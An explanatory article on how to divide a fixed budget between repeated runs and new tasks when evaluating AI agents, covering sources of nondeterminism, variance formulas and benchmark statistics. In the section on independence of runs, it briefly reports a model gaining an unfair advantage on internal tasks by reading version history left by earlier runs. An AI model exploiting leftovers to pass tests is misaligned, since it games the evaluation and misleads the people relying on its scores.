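# More runs or more tasks: dividing a fixed budget when evaluating AI agents

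## Why the same agent gets different results on the same task

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it run commands, search files, call other programs and read the results. The scaffold turns the model's text into actions and keeps a record of the work so far. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with rules for scoring them. An agent that solves a task today may fail at it tomorrow, even though nobody has changed the model, the scaffold or the task. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has to decide how much to spend on repeating tasks and how much on adding new ones.

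A task consists of a problem, an environment and a scoring rule. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is a folder containing an instruction, an isolated software environment and a test script. A run is one complete attempt at a task, usually scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the score measures the model and the scaffold together.

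The results of an evaluation fit in a table with one row per task and one column per run. The numbers below are invented.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Score | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 45% |

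Each column is one pass through the benchmark. An evaluator who ran every task once would have reported 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which pass they happened to get.

Each row has an underlying success probability, p_i, which is the chance that this agent succeeds on task i in a single run. The evaluator sees only successes and failures and has to estimate p_i from them. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a p_i of 0.4 or 0.8. The variance of a single run is p_i(1−p_i), which is zero when the agent always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, when p_i is one half. All the run-to-run variation in a score therefore comes from tasks that the agent sometimes but not always solves.

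With n tasks and R runs on each, the table has nR cells. If every run costs the same, the budget is nR runs. In practice, costs differ a good deal. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 report that Anthropic's model Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. When costs vary this much, it is better to measure the budget in money.

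### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs starts with how a language model writes, one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 64% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

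Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which ought to make them identical. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that identical requests get different answers mainly because server load, and with it batch size, varies. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes from their work, they say the effect is not unique to graphics processors (GPUs).

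A rounding difference can change a model's output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two runs whose answers diverged at such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The team ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was 1.04 points.

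In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) swapped the part of the serving software that computes attention and found different text on 39 to 55% of prompts, but stresses that changed text does not always mean a changed result. Numerical effects also occur in runs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities, found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

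Evaluators who control their own hardware can reduce this variation. Some software removes the effect of batch size on a single type of GPU, but it slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to a figure cited by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Their own method also makes the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, give identical results on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. Evaluators who use a model through a company's hosted service usually can't apply these fixes.

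An agent's results also depend on things outside the model. Web pages change, databases update, and other companies' services respond slowly or refuse requests. Even a closed environment can fail at random. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the system shut down any environment that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts with this rule and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher without the limit, but fewer crashes explain little of that gain. Raising the limit to as much as three times the specified resources left the score within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent solved more tasks because it could use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software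 packages. Repeated runs average out accidental shutdowns, but they don't correct for the memory limit's effect on p_i.

Time limits can also make an agent's results vary between runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents 120 seconds per question in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. Under such a rule, a run that needs about two minutes can pass or fail depending on server speed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and its maintainers report that frontier models rarely or never reach the limit.

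The last source is the grader, the part of the task that decides whether a run succeeded. A test script normally gives the same verdict on the same work, though some tests are flaky. A language model judge, as used by Mustahsan and colleagues, can give different verdicts on the same work. Many grading faults are consistent, however. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including overspecified instructions and underspecified tests. A test that rejects every correct solution gives every run a zero, so the results don't vary. Reruns can still help reveal such faults. According to Anthropic's guide, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent is to be incapable.

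### How a small difference grows

A different token often changes only the wording of an ordinary chat reply, but in an agent it can change the action taken. Hydari and Iqbal describe an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, each new token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one. In the outer loop, each finished message may contain an action, and the result of that action is added to the record the model uses at the next step.

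In their example of a customer-support agent handling a disputed refund, the command that looks up the order differs by only a few tokens from the one that passes the case to a human. Similarly, in a data-analysis agent, a few tokens separate a query for active accounts from a query for active and pending ones. Two runs that split at such a point work with different information from then on. Their outcomes can then differ, but they may still be the same, since many tasks have more than one route to a solution.

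### Ten passes over the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of these effects in coding agents. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and 0. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. These runs used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 tool calls per run. The two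 models that the researchers hosted themselves used about 3,500 GPU hours.

The table gives the mean score over ten passes, the standard deviation between passes and, in brackets, the gap between the best and worst pass. Means are percentages; the other figures are percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 (2.2) | 23.9 ± 1.4 (5.0) |
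| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 (3.6) | 22.3 ± 1.8 (5.4) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 (3.6) | 34.4 ± 1.5 (5.4) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 (3.2) | 19.2 ± 1.5 (4.6) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 (3.2) | 34.9 ± 1.5 (4.8) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 (6.0) | 35.4 ± 1.7 (5.8) |

All ten passes in a cell used the same tasks, so the standard deviations reflect only run-to-run variation. The gap between the best and worst pass, which ranges from 2.2 to 6.0 points, widens as passes accumulate. For ten passes it should be about three standard deviations, which is roughly what the table shows. The standard deviation is the better guide to how far a single pass is likely to fall from the average. It is still large enough to matter, because developers often present gains of two or three points as progress based on one pass per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how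 many passes it takes to detect a given improvement, and how much several attempts per task raise or lower the score.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. The standard deviation was no smaller in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and it was larger in four, though the increases may be chance because ten passes estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it for stability would have measured a much weaker agent. Changing the scaffold had an even larger effect on Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other.

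Bjarnason and colleagues then compared pairs of runs in nano-agent to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 after the shared opening instructions at temperature 1.0, and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the model's recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. In every case the median fell within the first 1% of the run. These results show when runs diverge but not how often the divergence changes the outcome, since many early differences must be harmless changes in wording.

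One pair of runs shows how a small early difference can decide the outcome. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began a plan to search for the class by name, and the other began a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, found the right place and passed.

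These results come from one benchmark and from models well below the frontier. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified are above 80%, according to Anthropic's guide. A stronger agent may vary less, but a high score alone doesn't guarantee that. If an agent averages 80% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score on a single pass is zero if it always solves the same 400 tasks, and 1.8 points if it has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both scaffolds also kept the full record of every run, whereas many commercial agents shorten or summarise theirs. The study did not measure how much variation that adds.

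### Four hundred runs, and what ties them together

Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 runs of equal cost. They could run 400 tasks once each, 100 tasks four times each, or 10 tasks 40 times each.

Running each task forty times gives the most information about individual tasks. If p_i, the agent's chance of success on a task, is one half, the observed share of successes on that task has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points after one run, 25 after four and 8 after forty. Running each task once covers forty times as many tasks for the same number of runs, but a single success can't show whether the agent always solves that task or was lucky.

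Comparisons of this kind normally assume that runs are independent once the task is fixed, so every run on task i succeeds with the same probability p_i, whatever happened in the other runs. Under this assumption, outcomes on the same task still resemble each other more than outcomes on different tasks, but only because they share p_i.

Caching is the most obvious reason that repeated runs on the same task may not be independent. If a service stores its answer to a request and returns the stored copy when the request is repeated, forty runs contain no more information than one. Material left over from earlier runs can also affect later ones. Anthropic found that Claude, its model, had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the version history left by previous runs. If, for a given task, the outcomes of any two runs have correlation ρ, R runs provide only as much information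 as R/(1+(R−1)ρ) independent runs. Even with a weak correlation of 0.2, four runs are equivalent to 2.5 independent runs and forty to 4.5, so the loss is greatest when a task is repeated many times.

Services also change over time, so p_i changes during the evaluation. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce different outputs over time and supplies an identifier for tracking changes to its systems. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect formally. The cause can be as simple as the date. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format of one Llama model includes the date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different input. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs when they would otherwise have produced matching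 ones.

Starting every run in a clean environment deals with leftovers from earlier runs. For drift in the service, Anthropic recommends running at several times and on several days. It also helps to complete one pass over all the tasks before starting the next, so that a change in the service appears as a difference between passes rather than between tasks.

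## The score on these tasks and the score on tasks like these

An evaluator who reruns a benchmark, even under perfect conditions, learns only about the tasks in it. Whether that is enough depends on what the score is for. A 60% success rate may describe how an agent does on those tasks, and it may also be used to estimate how the agent would do on a much larger set of similar tasks, most of which nobody has written.

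The fixed-benchmark score is the agent's true average success probability on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. With n tasks, it equals (p_1 + … + p_n)/n, where p_i is the agent's success probability on task i. The task-population score is the agent's true average success probability over all tasks of the kind that the benchmark samples. Evaluators usually estimate both scores with the share of runs that succeeded, but the uncertainty of that estimate depends on which score it is meant to estimate.

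*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a hypothetical population of tasks. Three quarters are hard, and the agent succeeds on them with probability 0.2. The rest are easy, and it succeeds on them with probability 0.8. The task-population score is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Suppose an evaluator draws four tasks at random from this population to make a benchmark. The chance of drawing three hard tasks and one easy one, which gives a fixed-benchmark score of exactly 0.35, is 42%. The chance that all four are hard, for a score of 0.2, is 32%, and the chance that two are easy, for a score of 0.5, is 21%. If two are easy, rerunning the benchmark brings the observed average closer to 0.5, and the evaluator can't tell from the results that the population score is 0.35.

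With unlimited reruns, each task's observed success rate converges to its true rate, p_i, so the fixed-benchmark score becomes exact. The standard error of the task-population score falls only to σ_b/√n, where n is the number of tasks and σ_b² is the between-task variance of p_i. Reducing it further requires more tasks.

Language researchers met this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and some verbs at random and compare how people handle them. One finds a statistically significant difference in favour of nouns, and the other finds one in favour of verbs. Both can be right about the words they picked, but they are wrong to generalize to all nouns and verbs, a mistake Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

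### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both scores. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as AI 800-3, calls the score on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the task population "generalized accuracy". Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, which has hard science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning problems; and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. The definitions also apply to agents, but the amounts of variation may differ because all three benchmarks consist of questions rather than agent tasks.

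NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares several ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. This method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide because it counts differences between questions as error even though the questions are fixed. A method that properly uses repeated trials gives narrower intervals for both.

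A generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. This type of regression estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly report that its model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

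NIST also found that scores can vary differently on two sets of questions with the same average. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to the next. For an evaluator estimating generalized accuracy, new questions would therefore help more on the table problems, and reruns would help more on the logic problems.

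### Twenty tasks, four hundred runs

Milletarì and Kundu give a simulated example in which the wrong calculation makes a result look almost three times as precise as it is. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from the range 0 to 1 and simulated 20 runs of each task, 400 runs in all. The average success rate was 48.25%. They calculated its standard error in two ways.

One calculation treats the 400 runs as if each came from a separate task. The variance of a single result is about 0.4825 × 0.5175 = 0.25, so the standard error is √(0.25/400), or 0.025, and the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 53%. The other calculation finds the success rate on each task and then estimates how precisely these 20 rates determine the population average. This gives a standard error of 0.073 and a 95% interval from about 34% to 63%.

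The smaller figure is wrong for the population score because the 20 runs of a task all share the same p_i. If the sample includes an unusually easy task, all 20 of its runs push the average up. If the evaluator had run 400 different tasks once each, an easy task would have affected only one of the 400 results, and 0.025 would have been the right standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same warning about pooling repeated answers to one question.

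The gap between the pooled standard error and the correct one widens with more runs. At 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would fall to about 0.011, while the correct one would stay near 0.07, because about 93% of its variance comes from the choice of tasks.

The pooled standard error of 0.025 is also wrong for the fixed-benchmark score, but here it is somewhat too large, because run-to-run variation alone gives 0.020. The gap can be much larger. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every pass scores 50%, so the fixed-benchmark score has no sampling error. With 100 such problems and one run each, the usual formula would still give a standard error of five points.

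### How many passes it takes to detect an improvement

When developers compare two agents, they often want to know how many times to run the whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues answer this with a standard power calculation. Let s be the standard deviation of an agent's score between passes, and Δ the true difference between the two agents. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, each agent needs at least

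R = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

passes. The table gives the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they use from their experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

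At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes 9 passes per agent, or 9,000 runs in total with 500 tasks. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 passes per agent, or 36,000 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the two differences require 14 and 53 passes per agent.

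These numbers apply only to the fixed-benchmark score, because s leaves out error from the choice of tasks. After 36 passes, a developer can expect to detect a one-point advantage on SWE-bench Verified, but may still not know whether that advantage would hold on another 500 tasks.

Suppose the between-task variance σ_b² is 0.15. With 500 tasks, differences between tasks alone give each agent's task-population score a standard error of √(0.15/500), or 1.7 percentage points, which reruns cannot reduce. A value of 0.15 is realistic for this benchmark. For an agent with average score m, the between-task and within-task variances add up to m(1−m). Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the nano-agent scaffold, so the total is 0.23. Its score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.06 and leaves about 0.17 between tasks.

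If two agents with σ_b² = 0.15 each ran on their own random sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be at least 2.4 points, even with unlimited reruns. The developer could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. But developers normally test both agents on the same tasks, which cancels part of the error. If the sample contains too many easy tasks, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes less than either score does.

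How much cancels depends on r, the correlation between the two agents' success probabilities across tasks. If both agents have the same between-task variance, the standard error that remains after unlimited reruns is √(2σ_b²(1−r)/n). In the example, it is 1.7 points when r is 0.5 and 0.8 points when r is 0.9. At r = 0.9, the smallest difference the developer could detect with 80% power is 2.2 points. Detecting a one-point difference in the population score with the same power would require a correlation of about 0.98.

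Correlations can be that high when the agents are closely related. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified to test two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from run-to-run variation. In that situation, reruns remove most of the uncertainty about both the score on these tasks and the score on tasks like these.

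Milletarì and Kundu compared a model with a further-trained version of itself on 104 booking tasks from a business-agent benchmark. The two versions scored 53.4% and 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference was 1.1 points in a paired comparison, but would have been 4.8 points if the scores were treated as independent.

### What "tasks like these" can mean

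All these calculations for the population score assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample. Miller, who proposed this approach for language model evaluations, asks evaluators to suppose that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but few benchmark makers choose their tasks at random.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. More often, benchmark makers chose items to cover a defined range of problems (55.2% at least in part) or filtered a larger collection by set rules (46.2%). Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Deliberate selection can represent a field better than a small random sample, but then the standard error formula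 no longer describes how far the score might be from the true score for that field.

SWE-bench Verified could stand for several populations of tasks. Its makers used human screening to select 500 tasks from 2,294, which came from code changes in 12 Python projects (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). The narrowest reading of "tasks like these" is other changes to those 12 projects that would have passed the same screening. A random-sample calculation is reasonable for that population. Most people who cite the score mean something broader, such as Python projects in general or software engineering as a whole.

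If the goal is to estimate an agent's score on Python projects in general, the number of projects matters as well as the number of tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied the published results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For a typical agent, differences between projects accounted for about 3.4% of the variance in outcomes, but their effect builds up when many tasks come from the same project. In samples of 40 tasks, the standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark and 9.0 points when they came from two projects. Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 random tasks would.

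Applying Qiu's figure to the full benchmark gives a rough estimate of how much the broader reading increases the standard error. If the 12 projects were a random sample of Python projects and contributed equal numbers of tasks, and an agent scored 50% with σ_b² = 0.15, the standard error after unlimited reruns would rise from 1.7 to about 3.1 points. The actual standard error would be higher, because the projects differ greatly in size and only three of them supply 40 tasks or more.

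The effect is much stronger when tasks are variants of one another. Qiu also tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates by changing details. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Adding variants of existing tasks should therefore help much less than the number of new tasks suggests.

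An unrepresentative mix of tasks causes a different kind of error. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are bug fixes, which an agent completes 90% of the time, and half are new features, which it completes 30% of the time. Its score is 60%. If four in five of its users' requests are for bug fixes, it will complete 78% of all their requests. Rerunning the tasks or adding more in the same proportions won't correct the 18-point gap, but an evaluator who knows the users' mix can correct it by weighting the two categories to match. In Qiu's results, samples that gave every eligible project an equal chance of selection scored three to four points too low on average, and weighting by difficulty removed most of the error.

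### Which score a decision needs

A regression test checks whether a change has made an agent worse, so the fixed-benchmark score is often enough. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each, with the same underlying model. With the tasks and model fixed, a change in the score could come only from the software or from run-to-run variation. Run-to-run variation is still substantial with 100 runs per release. If the within-task variance is 0.1, the standard error is about three points for each release and 4.5 points for the difference between two.

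A regression test can also support a broader conclusion at little extra cost, because two versions of the same system usually succeed on the same tasks. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a version altered to run faster, and counts the questions on which exactly one version is right. If the altered version is no worse, it should be wrong on no more than about half of these questions, apart from chance. In a typical case, with scores near 50% and disagreement on 10% of questions, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be for independent samples. The method could detect drops as small as 0.3 points across a set of benchmarks. The paper recommends leaving out questions on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree, since these add cost but no evidence of a decline. The score on the remaining questions then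 has little meaning by itself.

A capability claim, such as "this agent can fix most bugs in Python projects", is about a population of tasks. Wang argues that most evaluations make claims of this kind, so error bars based only on run-to-run variation are wrong for them. Ye is more permissive and regards the fixed-benchmark score as the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. The two positions are compatible if the developer words the conclusion carefully. The fixed-benchmark score is enough to support "agent A scores higher than agent B on SWE-bench Verified", but "agent A is better at fixing bugs" requires the population score.

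Capability claims also fail when a model has seen the benchmark's solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated in this way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites tests in which frontier models reproduced SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. A contaminated model may get the same high score on the fixed benchmark in every run, but it will score lower on new tasks of the same kind. Rerunning the public tasks can't reveal the difference. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses 100 tasks written for the benchmark and keeps 76 of them private.

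A few capability claims don't need a population of tasks. If a model solves an important open problem, to use Wang's example, nobody objects that the sample contains only one task.

A release decision usually depends on how the agent will perform for its users, so the developer needs a population score weighted to match their requests. In other cases, a company may have a complete list of operations that an agent must perform reliably before it goes into service. That list is then the whole population, so the company can spend its entire budget on reruns.

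## Why new tasks usually beat reruns for an average success rate

Most evaluators can't list every task that matters to them, so they estimate the task-population score from a sample of tasks. A run on a new task usually improves that estimate more than another run on an old one. A short calculation shows why, and also shows the most that reruns can contribute.

### The variance of the average

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a population and runs the agent R times on each. The agent's success rate on task i differs from the task-population score for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average for this agent, which contributes the between-task variance, σ_b². The agent may also have been lucky or unlucky in its R runs. Luck adds a variance of p_i(1−p_i)/R on task i, or σ_w²/R averaged over tasks, where σ_w² is the within-task variance. Good and bad luck balance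 out on every task, whatever its difficulty, so the two variances simply add up. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the sum by n:

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR)

With a fixed budget of B = nR runs, this becomes

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B

The term σ_w²/B stays the same however the evaluator divides the budget, while σ_b²/n falls only as the number of tasks rises. Any run helps average out luck, but only a run on a new task also helps average out differences between tasks.

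The table applies the formula to a budget of 400 runs and an agent that succeeds half the time on average, with σ_b² = 0.15 and σ_w² = 0.10.

| Tasks | Runs per task | σ_b²/n | σ_w²/B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.00025 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.00025 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 0.0038 | 0.00025 | 6.3 points |
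| 10 | 40 | 0.0150 | 0.00025 | 12.3 points |

For the same number of runs, the standard error is about five times as large with ten tasks as with 400. It is also hard to estimate the standard error from so few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual normal approximation gives error bars that are too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

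Running each task once also makes the standard error simple to calculate. Since σ_b² and σ_w² add up to m(1−m), where m is the agent's average success probability, the standard error is √(m(1−m)/n), the ordinary formula for a proportion. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, use the same fact to write the within-task variance as m(1−m) − σ_b². Single runs can't show how much of the variance is between tasks and how much is within them, but rerunning a small number of tasks can.

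Miller mainly brought the formula into language model evaluation, setting it out in 2024 for questions and repeated answers. The underlying statistics are much older and belong to generalizability theory, which studies the reliability of tests. Miller called adding questions the simplest way to reduce the variance and recommended reruns as a further step. In his worked example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, but six times as many questions with one run each would cut it by five sixths.

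### What the argument assumes

The case for running as many tasks as possible once each rests on five premises:

1. The evaluator wants one agent's average success probability over a population of tasks.
2. The tasks are independent random draws from that population.
3. For a given task, the outcome of one run does not affect the outcome of another.
4. A run on a new task costs no more than a rerun.
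5. Unused tasks remain.

If all five conditions hold, the best plan is to run B tasks once each. Each condition fails in some real evaluations, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

**The target may be the score on a fixed benchmark rather than a population average.** In that case, the choice of tasks causes no error once the agent has attempted all of them. The variance is then σ_w²/(nR), and only reruns can improve the estimate. An evaluator whose budget doesn't cover every task should still give priority to tasks the agent has not attempted. If they run a random n of the benchmark's N tasks, the between-task term is about (σ_b²/n)(1 − n/N), which reaches zero when n = N.

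Some questions don't involve an average over tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used a single coding task, with 52 runs for each pairing it tested, and scored the finished work on a continuous measure instead of pass or fail. This design is sensible for studying how much the results of identical runs differ, but it would be very poor for estimating an average score over a population of tasks.

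New tasks have less of an advantage when two agents are compared on the same tasks, because much of the between-task variance cancels. Wang found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger source of error in such comparisons. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from run-to-run variation. It was about a sixth for the two closely related training runs on SWE-bench Verified, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 runs per task there would make it possible to detect differences about a quarter as large as with a single run. New tasks would still be slightly better in that case, since 400 tasks run once would give a standard error 4% lower than 100 tasks run four times. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that when the aim is to rank the underlying models rather than complete agents,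 testing too few scaffolds can limit precision however many tasks there are.

**The tasks may not be independent draws.** New tasks that resemble the old ones, like the problem variants in Qiu's tests, reduce the between-task term by less than the formula predicts. Miller gives another example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Adding tasks also doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

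**Runs may not be independent.** Caching makes reruns less informative, which strengthens the case for new tasks. But a slow server can lower the success rate on many tasks at once, and running more tasks at the same time doesn't average out that effect. In one project in *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, the success rate fell from 60% to 25% between two runs with the same model and settings, which suggests that outcomes can shift together.

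**New tasks may cost more than reruns.** The formula counts runs but leaves out the work of writing each task, building its environment and checking its scoring rule. When that work is expensive, running fewer tasks a few times each can be a better use of the money than running more tasks once.

**The tasks may run out.** The public validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, has 165 questions. An evaluator with 400 runs can cover all of them twice and have 70 runs left. Once the evaluator has used every question, only reruns can reduce the variance further, and they cannot reduce it below the between-task term.

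### The most that reruns can achieve

How close an evaluator already is to that limit depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

An ICC of 1 means that the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, so a rerun gives no new information. A rerun is as good as a new task when the ICC is 0, because every task then has the same success probability.

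With one run per task, the variance is (σ_b² + σ_w²)/n. With unlimited reruns, it falls to σ_b²/n. The ratio of the two is the ceiling, the largest factor by which reruns can cut the variance:

Ceiling = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b² = 1/ICC

The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it can shrink by at most a factor of the square root of the ceiling. The next table shows how much the interval for the task-population score narrows when the evaluator adds runs on the same tasks.

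| ICC | Ceiling | 2 runs per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 19% | 34% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 3% | 4% | 5% |

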